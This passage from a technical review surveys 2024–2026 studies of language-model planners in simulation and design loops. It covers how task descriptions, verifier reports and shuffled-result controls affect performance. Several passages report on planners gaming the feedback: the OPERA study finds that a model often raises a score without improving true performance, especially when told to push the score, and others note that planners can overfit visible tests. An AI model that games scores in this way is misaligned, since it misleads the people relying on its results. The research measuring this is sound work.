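About a third of the gain disappeared when the magnitudes no longer matched the names, so typical values matter. Most of the rest depended on the names being on the right columns. Telling the model to treat the names as informative added almost nothing (0.014), which suggests that effort is better spent on naming the columns correctly.

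In a further test, Ma and colleagues had models predict how far a cantilever beam bends. The deflection is inversely proportional to the beam's width and to the cube of its depth. Every example beam had equal width and depth, so the examples didn't show which number was the depth. For a new beam twice as wide as it is deep, mixing up the two changes the predicted deflection by a factor of four. The models followed the labels, and when the researchers swapped the labels, the predictions generally reversed too. Across 25 physical formulas, swapping the labels reversed the predictions in 69% of 2,500 paired tests.

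Wrong labels can also be hard to correct with data. Predictions scored +1 if they followed the labels and −1 if they followed the reverse. When all five examples contradicted the labels, the score fell only to −0.24, compared with −0.86 when there were no labels. For soil shear strength, the models kept following the labels despite five contradictory examples. With 20 examples, the labels' influence faded as the number of contradictory examples grew, but a computationally demanding simulator may never produce 20 results. A mislabelled field could therefore use up much of a planner's budget.

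### Full, partial, absent and misleading knowledge

A description can also state domain knowledge outright. Han and colleagues tested this with a cheap and an expensive simulation of a lithium-ion cell that has seven design variables. Before the search, the language model compares 24 pairs of designs in the way shown above. A statistical procedure turns its answers into a function $y_{\text{LLM}}(x)$, which estimates where the cheap simulation needs more or less correction. The full prediction for the expensive result is

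$$y_{\text{H}}(x) = \rho_{\text{data}}\, y_{\text{L}}(x) + \rho_{\text{LLM}}\, y_{\text{LLM}}(x) + \delta(x),$$

where $y_{\text{L}}$ is the cheap result and $\delta$ the remaining error. The expensive results determine the two weights, $\rho_{\text{data}}$ and $\rho_{\text{LLM}}$, and Bayesian optimisation picks the next design. The language model never sees an expensive result, so this is a test of the description alone.

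The researchers tested four language models, each with four levels of knowledge. They ran each combination 20 times. In each run, the optimiser started with a different set of seven designs and chose eight more. The last column below compares the average shortfall from the best known design during the run with the shortfall of the same optimiser without a language model.

| Knowledge | What the prompt contained | Change in shortfall |
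|---|---|---|
| Full | The missing physics and five conditions that make it matter more | 45% smaller on average |
| Partial | The missing physics in general terms and one rough indicator | About 20% larger |
| Absent | Anonymised numbers | None |
| Misleading | The physics reversed | About 20% larger |

Changing the knowledge shifted the result about 6.3 times as much as changing the language model. The ratio was 3.2 when calculated separately for each set of starting designs. Both ratios depend on what the researchers chose to compare, since the knowledge ranged from correct to deliberately reversed, while all four models were recent ones from OpenAI. The choice of model still mattered a lot with full knowledge, where the reduction in shortfall ranged from 24% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol.

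Surprisingly, partial knowledge did about as badly as reversed knowledge, even though all of it was true. This may be because the prompt presented the gap between the two cheap results as a rough guide and included an instruction not to assume any detailed rules about single variables. The model probably had such rules available, but the prompt steered it towards a weak indicator instead. The harm is also less certain than the benefit, as only one of the eight partial or misleading combinations was significantly worse after correction for multiple tests.

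The optimiser can give $\rho_{\text{LLM}}$ a negative sign, which would correct answers that are exactly backwards but not a function with the wrong shape. The misleading prompt changed both which questions the model answered and how it answered them.

Han and colleagues also removed the five conditions one at a time. With all five, the best energy density averaged over the run was 24.8 Wh/L higher than without a language model. Removing the statement about thick electrodes and separators reduced this gain by 13.8 Wh/L, and removing the one about high current and low temperature reduced it by 11.8. Removing a separate statement about separator thickness reduced it by only 1.0, because the statement about thick electrodes and separators already covered it. Much of the benefit therefore came from two statements, but someone had to know which physics the simplified simulation left out.

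### Supplied rules need checking

A planner may read a rule, or even write one, and then break it. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *What Should an LLM Know?*, studied this on 49 optimisation problems, many of them about settings for databases, compilers and other software. Each method could measure 24 configurations. The language model saw four measured configurations and proposed four more, and a simple optimiser then chose the rest. The researchers counted how often each method landed in the statistically best group:

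| What the language model received or did | Best group, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Four examples only | 36 |
| Wrote rules before proposing | 36 |
| Read retrieved documentation | 33 |
| Read a summary of ten exploratory measurements | 33 |
| Wrote rules, then checked each proposal against them | 44 |
| No language model (EZR, a simple optimiser) | 34 |

The rules helped only when the model checked each proposal separately and revised any that broke them. Documentation was in the best group on 12 of 15 small problems, but on only 9 of 17 problems with more than 11 parameters. General documents rarely include guidance on how to combine a dozen settings. The exploratory measurements counted toward the same total of 24, so that method had fewer left for the search.

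The advantage of checking is smaller than the counts suggest, since the average distance from an ideal result fell only from 0.196 to 0.186. The checking method also made seven model calls instead of one, and the study did not test revising proposals without any rules, so some of the gain may come from revision alone. The study tested only GPT-OSS-120B, which is well behind current models. Newer models may break their own rules less often.

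In a smaller test, nine specialists reviewed the model's rules for eight of the problems and accepted 47 of 61 claims as written. The reviewed rules reached the best group on seven of the eight problems, but so did EZR, which needs neither a specialist nor a language model.

The check in Srinivasan and Menzies still relies on a language model's judgment. When ordinary software can test a rule, it makes sense to put the rule in the harness as well as in the description. The energy loop's script, for example, tests ranges and permitted steps.

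### From a city model to a list of rooftops

Spatial problems are harder to describe because most coordinates are useless. Zhou, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Agents in the Scene*, had a planner place one to six mobile-phone base stations in each of two districts of Hong Kong, each about 750 by 600 metres. A ray-tracing simulation follows radio signals as they reflect off buildings, and the score is the share of outdoor ground with adequate signal. A planner that writes free coordinates may put a station inside a building or on a wall. The harness therefore converts the 3D model into a list of usable places:

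1. It keeps the small triangles of building surface that slope by at most 10 degrees, lie at least 5 metres up and have open sky above them.
2. It merges neighbouring triangles at about the same angle into rooftop patches.
3. It trims 1.5 metres from the edge of each patch and drops patches that are too small.
4. It sets the antenna 10 metres above whichever point the planner chooses.

The description lists each patch's identifier, building, position, height, outline and usable area. The planner can pick any point within a patch, so locations stay continuous but are always physically possible.

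Two kinds of planner call use this list. The regular call also includes the best layout so far, earlier results, lessons from previous rounds and advice on what to change. The exploratory call also includes a summary of the places already tried and the regular call's new proposals, so that the planner can look elsewhere. After the simulation, a second language model, the *reflection agent*, reads the 3D scene and the results, which include each station's coverage, the area that only that station covers, and the overlap between stations. It then writes a diagnosis, advice for the next round and lessons to keep.

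The static list isn't enough to choose between sites. In one case, two rooftops in the east of a district looked similar in height and suitability. In simulation, one added only 0.27% of the ground to what a second station in the southwest already covered, while the other added 20.6%, presumably because of their surroundings. The planner kept the better rooftop and moved the southwest station to a higher roof nearby, which raised total coverage from 45.5% to 52.7%.

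Zhou and colleagues compared the full loop with one that returned only the coverage score and one that returned no feedback. Averaged over all settings, the full loop added 11.3 percentage points over no feedback in the first district and 5.1 in the second. Over the score alone, it added 13.2 and 4.7 points, so the score alone did slightly worse than no feedback in the first district. These comparisons remove the detailed results, the second look at the geometry and the written advice together, so they can't show which of the three matters most.

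Exploration helped in moderation. With four proposals per round, making one exploratory raised coverage in the first district by 4.5 points on average. In the second district, it made little difference with one or two stations but helped with three to five.

No experiment tests the effect of the patch list, such as a run with free coordinates. A rival language-model method, LaBa, read summaries of the same kind of surfaces and covered 39.8% of the first district with three stations. The full loop covered 61.3% with its smallest budget, though that still allowed two layouts per round, so a good list of places evidently doesn't guarantee a good search. The strongest competitor was a conventional greedy method that simulates 800 possible locations and adds the most useful station each time. With its largest budget, the planner matched or beat the greedy method in seven of 12 cases and was never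 more than 3.1 points behind. The planner used 60 single-station simulations for one station and 360 for six.

### When a familiar name misleads

The recall that makes names useful can also lead a model to the wrong problem. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) describes tests in which language models had to turn reworded puzzles into formal constraints. In a Sudoku variant, the word "maximize" apparently led models to treat the task as an optimisation problem, although it only asked for a valid arrangement. Asking for speed can also cause errors. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), models wrote solvers for 100 combinatorial problems, with and without a request for efficiency. The request typically made the solvers only 3 to 12% faster, and on some problems far fewer answers were correct. In some cases the models had replaced a complete search with an approximation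 or added unverified limits.

Famous names can mislead models in the laboratory sciences too. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested five models on seven datasets from past experiments, using three versions of the prompt: one with full names and chemical properties, one with the properties but generic labels instead of names, and one with neither. On average, the chemical information helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a slight harm to a benefit of more than two and a half batches. When the prompt included the protein name "TrpB", GPT-5.4 chose aromatic amino acids too often, even though they gave worse results on average. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 also consistently avoided the best ligand in a reaction dataset.

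Versions with full names often performed about as well as those with generic labels, so the models seem to have drawn mostly on the stated properties. This suggests that when a task resembles a famous one, the description can keep the physical role, units and properties of each variable but replace the name of the protein, benchmark or puzzle with a neutral label. If the task differs from the textbook version, the description should state the difference.

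## What should the verifier report back?

The verifier's report determines what the planner can learn from each attempt. In the beam example, the planner needed one more simulation when the report gave the deflection, and six more when it gave only "pass" or "fail". Several 2026 studies in chip design, optics, robotics and equation discovery varied only the report. Planners usually did best when it showed where a fault began or which condition a design broke. Other kinds of detail helped less reliably and made results worse on some tasks.

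### From a verdict to a suggested repair

Suppose the beam also has a limit on stress, and the 30 mm design breaks both limits. The verifier could return any of these:

| Level | Example | What the planner can infer | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail | Something has to change | Long search by trial and error |
| Score | 0.68, where 1 meets every limit | Whether the last change helped | The score may rise for the wrong reason |
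| Limits with margins | Deflection 48% over its limit, stress 12% over | Which requirements fail, and roughly how large a change they need | Designs may end up right at a limit |
| Located fault | Stress 12% over its limit at the upper edge beside the wall | Which part to look at | The cause may be somewhere else |
| Full field | Displacement and stress at every point | Anything the simulation computed | Fills the context, or requires analysis tools |
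| Suggested repair | Increase the depth to 34.2 mm | Little is left to infer | Gives away the answer, and may be wrong |

A score can be as informative as a margin when there is only one requirement, but a score that combines several doesn't show the planner which requirement changed it.

Real reports often mix levels. The code checks in structural design, for instance, combine a margin with advice on the direction of change. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) prints a report from ALFWorld, a simulated household where a language model does chores by text command. The report gives a verdict (failed), a score (0.0), the number of steps (30) and a check of each goal condition. The attempt met two conditions about where things should be, but it left a device switched off and ended without the required object in hand. A planner given only the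 verdict and score could not distinguish this attempt from one that met none of the conditions.

A full field can be far too long for a prompt. The stent loop puts a short table in the message and the rest in files, which is probably a good default for any large simulation.

Detailed reports can also leak the answer. If a suggested repair contains the solution, a good result is not evidence of the planner's knowledge. More subtly, if the tests that produce the feedback also decide the final result, the planner can fit its design to those tests. Checking the final design with held-out tests guards against this.

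### Taking the simulator away

*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent does without simulation results. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with a coding harness, had to build models in Simulink, a program that simulates dynamic systems such as aircraft controls or electric drives. In the restricted condition, it could build, inspect and compile a model but not run it. Over ten tasks with three runs each, the average score fell from 78.5 to 7.9 out of 100.

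The agent had done well on these ten tasks with full access, and each came from a different engineering field. Its average over all 101 tasks in the benchmark was 42.9. Tasks picked for high scores tend to include some lucky ones, so the scores might have fallen a little on a rerun even with full access. Scores also have little room to fall on tasks the agent already fails. The drop is therefore not an estimate for a typical task, but it is much too large to be luck, and the agent did worse on all ten.

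Nearly half of the runs without simulation delivered no model file and scored zero, and the models that were delivered averaged only about 15. The agent evidently relied on running its models to get them to work at all. Since the restriction removed every level of feedback at once, the experiment can't show which parts of the simulation results mattered.

### Conditions that a score leaves out

A score that omits something important can mislead a planner. *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in three simulated optical experiments: shaping a laser beam, reconstructing a 3D surface from projected patterns, and measuring a surface by interference. At each step, a language model chose a change to the experiment, such as a different pattern or a new reconstruction step.

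The harness always returned a score. In half of the conditions it also returned *residuals*, which each measure how far the experiment departs from one physical requirement, such as keeping light inside the target region. The researchers calculated true performance separately, against a reference that the planner never saw. They also varied the instruction, asking for either the next valid step or an immediate increase in the score.

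The table shows how often a decision raised the score without improving the true performance, based on 7,486 decisions across 90 problems:

| Instruction | Score only | Score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the next valid step | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Raise the score now | 39.0% | 1.9% |

Emphasising the score added about 15 percentage points when the planner saw only the score, but only one point when it also saw the residuals. In beam shaping, for example, the score could rise as light moved outside the intended region, because the score did not fully count that light.

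Reporting one number besides the score can provide much of this benefit. In a separate control, Xu and colleagues merged all the residuals into a single total violation. The rate of empty score increases was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% with the total added and 2.3% with the separate residuals, so adding the total brought three quarters of the improvement. A harness that can't report each condition separately should at least report the total violation apart from the score.

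Labels mattered too, as they did in the environment description. The planner needed more of its experiment budget when it received the correct residuals without names and in a scrambled order. Restoring the names, units, directions and limits saved 8.6% of the full budget, and adding a description of each condition saved another 5.3%.

Fewer empty score increases also went with better results. On 270 new problems, the planner with residuals reached the target and stayed there in 75.8% of cases, compared with 33.9% to 60.1% for four simpler strategies. One of these strategies chose by the score alone, and another received meaningless numbers in the same format as the residuals.

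The language model added less than these figures suggest. A fixed rule given the same residuals used only 0.9% more of the budget overall. It was slightly more efficient than the language model in familiar conditions and slightly less efficient when conditions shifted. Most of the value therefore came from the residuals, which even a simple program could use. The planners were fairly old models with their reasoning modes switched off, so current models may get more out of the same report.

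A report can also be accurate but cover only part of the goal. In *AID-SR*, a framework that Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Bridging Language and Physics*, built around GPT-5, a language model designs flexible robots whose segments move when motors pull on tendons. The feedback has four layers:

- A physics simulator loads the design and runs standard motor tests. Fixed rules turn constant sensor readings, rapid oscillations or sudden resets into diagnoses such as ineffective motors, self-collision or numerical instability.
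- Another agent places the robot in its task environment, and the simulator tests it again.
- A language model acts as a judge and criticises designs that are incomplete or unsuited to the task.
- An engineer can add comments in plain language.

Without the physical tests, none of the designs was valid. Without the judge, task success fell from 70.7% to 60.0% for pushing a button and from 53.3% to 33.3% for crawling on flat ground. With the three automatic layers, 96.2% of designs across 14 tasks were valid, but only 26.7% succeeded at their task after the robot was trained to use its motors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the loop gives no useful feedback on task performance. The missing feedback probably explains part of the gap between validity and success, but completing a task is also harder than staying stable, and the brief, uniform training may have kept some good designs from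 succeeding. If task performance is the goal, the verifier should measure and report it, even roughly.

### Where the fault began

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for located feedback. Four agents, built on recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, designed circuits that run a small language model. These circuits store values at each step and read them again later, so a wrong value may leave the current output correct but spoil one several steps afterwards.

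The researchers built a small example of this problem, a circuit whose memory saves the same entry twice whenever the next part of the circuit is busy. The stored data first go wrong at step 2, the numerical outputs at step 5, and the circuit's choice of word at step 6. A report on the outputs shows that two of four numbers are off by one at step 5. A report on the stored values shows that the memory holds four entries instead of two at step 2, which points almost directly to the double save.

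In the main experiment, each agent attempted the same 32 versions of three tasks under three kinds of feedback, for 384 attempts per kind. *Output-only* feedback reported wrong outputs. *Coarse-state* feedback also reported that some stored value was wrong. *Full-state* feedback gave the position of the first wrong value, along with the expected and actual numbers.

| Feedback | Designs that passed the final tests | Agent-hours per passing design | Found a stored-value defect | Repaired it |
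|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only | 144 of 384 | 13.4 | Not measurable | Not measurable |
| Coarse-state | 208 of 384 | 9.3 | 142 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| Full-state | 295 of 384 | 6.5 | 151 of 166 | 123 of 166 |

Full-state feedback doubled the number of passing designs compared with output-only feedback, with nearly the same total agent time. It was better for every agent on every task, by 25 to 47 percentage points. It also beat coarse-state feedback in all 12 combinations of agent and task, though the difference was statistically clear in only seven.

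The last two columns help explain the gain. When warned only that some stored value was wrong, agents found the defect in 84% of the affected attempts. Giving them the value's exact location raised this only to 91%, but it raised repairs much more, from 51% to 74%. A warning is enough for agents to start searching with their simulation tools. The location probably helps more during repair, because after each attempted fix the agent can see whether the first wrong value has disappeared or moved to a later step.

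An agent can sometimes fix a bug without being told where it is. In the small example, Wang and colleagues gave one agent the output report in one run and the stored-value report in another, and it made the same correct one-line change both times. Working back from a symptom is much harder in the real tasks, where a complete design runs to thousands of lines.

Agents could tell more accurately whether they had finished when they received full-state feedback. This feedback includes the correct values for the practice tests, so it could have encouraged agents to fit their designs to those tests. The final tests used new data and conditions, and agents never saw the results. On the largest of the three tasks, 105 designs made with full-state feedback passed every check the agent could see, and 101 of them passed the final tests. With output-only feedback, 77 designs passed the visible checks,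 but only 49 of them passed the final tests.

Even the final tests missed some defects. When the researchers ran 69 accepted designs from the wider benchmark on new sequences, 45 failed at least once within the required number of steps. Better feedback also can't make up for a lack of time. Of the 89 attempts that failed despite full-state feedback, 43 ran out of budget, and in 39 of those the agent had already repaired the stored values or they had never been defective.

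Feedback that locates errors also depends on an accurate verifier. *GNNVerifier* (2026) uses a neural network to flag doubtful steps in a plan and doubtful links between them. When the researchers replaced this network with a simpler one that judged each part largely in isolation, the corrected plans were worse in several settings than plans made without a verifier.

### The right unit

A robot's movement has no single natural unit for a report. The harness could describe the whole attempt, every motion, or every meaningful step such as finding a tool and grasping it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, compared all three. Claude Opus 5 wrote a control program, read a report on its performance in simulation and revised the program. The table gives the success rates in new scenes, in percent:

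| Report on | Overall | Hanging a tool | Packing syringes | Meshing gears | Inserting a USB-C plug | Routing a cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole attempt | 25 | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Every motion | 36 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Every meaningful step | 52 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 |

In the tool-hanging task, the robot has to hang up a wrench by its ring. When the verifier reported on the whole attempt, the planner kept changing the final reach, because that was where the robot visibly missed. The actual mistake came earlier, when the program estimated the ring's position incorrectly. Reports on every motion could not show this error directly, since estimating a position isn't a motion. Reports on every meaningful step included the estimate, and the success rate rose to 90%.

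For packing syringes, by contrast, the shortest report gave the best result by a wide margin. A syringe lying across the opening of its box already shows what went wrong, and the extra detail may have drawn the planner's attention to steps that didn't need changing. Each program was tested on only ten new scenes, so small differences on a single task could be chance, but a fall from 90% to 50% is harder to dismiss.

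The same study varied how the report described positions. Reporting only the outcome led to 19% success overall. Adding the positions of all objects in room coordinates raised this to 30%, and giving positions relative to the objects raised it to 40%. Both kinds of coordinates describe the same scene, so the planner could in principle have converted one into the other, but it often failed to. Marking functional parts, such as the ring of the wrench, raised success to 52%. A harness can easily calculate such quantities, so it makes sense to include them in the report.

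Summarizing a report is a less certain way to shorten it. In chip design, *VeriTrace* (2026) has a separate agent inspect the *waveforms*, which record every signal in a circuit over time, and write a short diagnosis for the agent that repairs the circuit. On three difficult problems about circuits that move between states, this raised the success rate from between 0 and 33% to 100%. On one of them, it cut the text that the models processed from 619,000 to 110,000 tokens (words or parts of words). However, each problem had only three runs, and simpler circuits were solved every time with or without the separate agent.

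*MoMHa* (2026) found the opposite in a loop that improves the software around a language model. On a text-classification task, the best accuracy was 41.0% when the planner saw only scores, 34.9% when it also saw written summaries, and 57.0% when it saw the full record of each example. The summaries probably did worse because they hid which of several model calls had failed. *VeriTrace*'s diagnoses were also short, but they were meant to identify the cause. A summary should therefore include the location of the fault, and the planner should be able to open the original record when the summary isn't enough.

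### Feedback for a planner that proposes theories

When a planner proposes an equation instead of a part, locating the fault means finding how the equation fails to fit the data. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which Claude Opus 5.5 proposes forms of equation, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off. Numerical software then fits the constants, compares the forms and chooses the next experiment.

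For each form $m$, the software calculates the evidence $Z_m$, which is the probability of the data averaged over the plausible values of the constants:

$$Z_m = \int p(\text{data} \mid \theta, m)\, \pi_m(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the constants, and $\pi_m(\theta)$ describes which values are plausible before any data arrive. If the software treats all forms as equally likely at the start, the weight of each form is its share of the total evidence:

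$$w_m = \frac{Z_m}{\sum_j Z_j}.$$

The planner can receive two kinds of feedback. *Beliefs* include the evidence, the weights and the fitted constants. *Diagnostics* are each form's residuals, the differences between its predictions and the measurements, scaled by the expected noise.

Residuals complement the weights because the weights always add up to 1, even if every equation in the list is wrong. A poor equation can therefore get a weight near 1 just because the others are worse, and residuals can reveal this. If a straight line's predictions are too high at both ends of the range and too low in the middle, the true relationship is curved, and the planner should propose an equation that is curved too.

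Yuh and colleagues switched the ranking and the residuals on and off separately, without changing how the software fitted equations and chose experiments. On benchmarks about enzyme reactions and force laws, the final prediction error was lowest with both kinds of feedback and highest with neither. Either kind alone generally helped, but their relative contributions differed between the benchmarks. A planner that has to invent new forms should therefore get both. On the enzyme benchmark, the prompts left out the variable names and the task description, so the planner was probably using mathematical rather than chemical knowledge to interpret the feedback.

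### When a fuller report adds little

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) compared four feedback conditions on the same tasks. Seven models wrote control software for simulated equipment, such as a pump that must keep a tank between two levels and switch off if its sensor fails. In the most restricted condition, the model submitted once without testing anything. In the second, it could run its own tests before a single submission. In the other two, it could submit repeatedly and received either a pass/fail result or a detailed report from the hidden tests.

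| Passes out of 15 | One blind submission | Own tests, one submission | Repeated, pass/fail | Repeated, full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

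The last two columns give the fairest test of the full report, because both allow repeated submissions. The full report added eight passes in total, with all of the gains coming from the four middle models. GPT-5.4 had almost no room to improve, and the 2B model rarely managed to submit anything. With 15 runs per cell, two cells would have to differ by about seven passes for the difference to be reliably detectable, so the results for single models are suggestive at best.

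The full report also described the hidden tests that decided whether a program passed, so some of its gain may come from fitting the program to those tests. Allowing repeated submissions instead of one raises a similar problem, because it also gives the model more guesses.

Having the model test its own work added almost nothing here (39 passes against 37), in contrast to the collapse in SimuVerity. The tasks differed, and the SimuVerity agent was already good at its ten tasks with simulation. A small control program is also easier to get right from a written description than a complete model of an aircraft or a drivetrain.

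Full records can also worsen a model's results. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier chip-design benchmark, ChipBench, that gave models a faulty circuit with or without waveforms. The waveforms improved the results of eight models and worsened those of 13. This is consistent with *VeriTrace*, where the waveforms became useful only after a dedicated agent read them.

Models also differ in how well they use the same report. In another part of the robotics study, Chen and colleagues gave several models identical feedback for two rounds. Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting rose from 45% to 74%, while GPT-6 Astra, which did well on the stent, rose only from 43% to 48%. Anyone who switches models should therefore test the report format again.

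The format of the prompt can easily spoil such tests. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small models repeat a call they have just seen fail, compared six ways of presenting past steps. In an early version, the prompt showed the reply format as a short dialogue, and the models copied a speaker label into their answers, which the harness then rejected as invalid. This happened more often with some presentations than with others, so the researchers had to discard a full run because the label, rather than the feedback, could have caused the differences in results.

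## Does the model use the feedback, or only its prior knowledge?

A loop can end with a good design even if the planner ignored every result. Suppose three planners work on the beam from the first example. One has seen many similar beams in training and starts with 35 mm, another tries round numbers until one passes, and the third reads the deflection and applies the cube law. All three end within a millimetre of each other, but only the third learned anything from the simulator.

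Falsifying a result shows the difference between the planners. If the harness reports that the 30 mm beam sank by 10 mm instead of the true 7.4 mm, the planner with the cube law will propose 37.8 mm, and the other two will carry on as before. Most controlled experiments on feedback use some version of this method.

Whether the model uses the feedback affects how to allocate evaluations. If the gain comes from prior knowledge, one or two proposals may be enough. If it comes from many guesses and a good verifier, the guesses can be evaluated in parallel, without a loop.

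### Four tests

| Test | What the researcher changes | What a worse result shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The planner gets the original prompt every time, and the verifier picks from the same number of candidates | Reading the history beats plain guessing | Whether the results helped, or only the list of past attempts |
| Withheld results | The planner sees its past candidates but not how they did | The results themselves helped | Whether a simple rule could have used them just as well |
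| Shuffled results | The planner sees real results attached to the wrong candidates | It matters to the planner which result belongs to which candidate | How much of the gap comes from false results doing harm |
| Changed task text | The first prompt has different names or a different description | The first proposals draw on the text | Whether later results would have made up the difference |

The anonymised descriptions discussed earlier are one example of changing the task text. Shuffling is the strictest check on format because it preserves the prompt's length, layout and number of successes.

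Each test can measure the planner's next proposal or the final result. To measure the next proposal, the researcher only has to replay a recorded conversation with one thing altered, without running new simulations. The stent study's shuffled-results control worked this way. To show that feedback improves the final result, the researcher has to run the whole loop with and without the alteration.

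### Guessing with a good checker

Doubts about whether models use feedback began with planning puzzles. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, for example, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A sound verifier checked every answer. In the feedback conditions, GPT-4 saw its past attempts and had up to 15 rounds. In the resampling condition, it got the same prompt each time, without its past attempts.

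| Problems solved out of 100 | One guess | Told only that it was wrong | Told the first error | 15 fresh guesses | 25 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Blocks World, obscured names | 4 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Fresh guesses made without feedback kept most of the gain, and outside ordinary Blocks World, 25 of them beat every kind of feedback. They also use fewer tokens per guess, since the prompt never grows. But the verifier was essential, because when the researchers took GPT-4's most common answer out of 15 instead of using the verifier to choose, the scores were about the same as for one guess.

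A little probability shows why filtering is so powerful. If each guess succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ guesses succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each guess has a probability $p = 0.05$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $k = 15$ independent guesses is right is 54%. GPT-4 solved only 28% of Game of 24 problems with 15 guesses, presumably because some problems are much harder than others and nearly all guesses at the hard ones fail. That was still more than five times as many problems as it solved with one guess.

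In Blocks World, naming the first faulty action raised GPT-4's score from 60 to 87, well above what even 25 fresh guesses achieved. Stechly and colleagues describe the differences between kinds of feedback as very small, which is fair for the other three puzzles but not for this one. The benefit vanished when the researchers obscured the names, although the verifier still pointed to the first faulty action. Perhaps GPT-4 could use the location of a fault only when it knew what the actions meant, which would be a case of feedback unlocking domain knowledge. This is only a suggestion, because GPT-4 solved so few of the obscured problems in any condition.

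### A biology agent that ignored its results

Feedback should help more in biology experiments than in planning puzzles, because nobody can work out from a description which genes will matter in a particular cell. In *BioDiscoveryAgent*, Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) built an agent that chooses which genes to disrupt in cells, reads which ones had the desired effect (the hits) and chooses the next batch. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent did 21% better on average than Bayesian optimisation across six datasets, so it appeared to be learning from the experiments.

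Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, reran the agent with shuffled results. They used recorded measurements of more than 18,000 genes in each of five datasets, and the agent chose five batches of 128. In the control, they paired the genes with random outcomes from the same experiment, changing both the measured values and the hit labels. These are the average numbers of hits over the five datasets:

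| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Scrambling the experimental results did not lower any model's performance. Gupta and colleagues concluded that language models "fail to perform in-context experimental design", meaning they don't adapt their choice of experiments to the results in the prompt.

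Claude 3.5 Sonnet's row is the strongest evidence of the three, because the model did far better than chance and still didn't need the true results. Picking 640 genes at random would find about 31 hits on average, so Qwen2 did no better than chance and Llama only slightly better. A model that can barely tell promising genes from unpromising ones probably can't interpret a list of hits either. However, the averages cover only five runs per dataset, and the researchers failed to reproduce some of the original agent's scores, possibly because the model behind it had changed.

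### Newer models respond to results

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and many more runs in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (March 2026). Their data come from Cell Painting, which stains parts of a cell and measures thousands of features in microscope images. For each of ten features, the planner chose ten batches of 100 genes from about 8,000, looking for genes whose removal changes that feature. The researchers ran every condition ten times per feature.

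| Average hits | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Results withheld | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Results shuffled | – | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True results, more image data and a list of hypotheses | – | 31.4 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits. With results withheld, the two models performed equally well, so their prior knowledge helped them about equally. Seeing the true results added 8.9 hits for Sonnet 4.6 but only 1.7 for Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Transcripts show that when one gene from a known protein complex was a hit, Sonnet 4.6 then tested the remaining members of that complex.

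The older model, Sonnet 4.5, may have had trouble carrying out its ideas. By the sixth batch, about 60% of the genes it proposed were not in the library. They were real genes, often from the right families, but the model had stopped following the list of available genes in its prompt. The harness replaced them with random genes. Over the whole run, 45% of Sonnet 4.5's proposals were unavailable, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. Wainrib and colleagues point out that the upgrade changed many abilities at once, so they can't attribute the improvement solely to the drop in unavailable proposals.

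On the three hardest features, Sonnet 4.6 found 26 to 41% fewer hits with shuffled results than with none, because it pursued gene families that only appeared to work. The gap between true and shuffled results (10.9 hits) therefore overstates the benefit of true results, and the gap between true and withheld results (8.9 hits) is the fairer measure.

Even that figure partly reflects help from the harness, which also counted the first letters of the successful genes' names and put the most common prefixes in the prompt. Related genes often share a prefix, so ordinary software was doing part of the inference. The planner was never tested without this hint.

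The broadest test, *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, September 2026), used 20 CRISPR screens, experiments that alter genes one by one and record the effect on cells. The planner again chose ten batches of 100 genes. In the control, the planner received the list of genes it had already tested but not which of them were hits. The scores give the number of hits as a multiple of what random choice would find.

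| Model | With results | Results withheld | Share of the advantage over random choice that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 91% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 89% |
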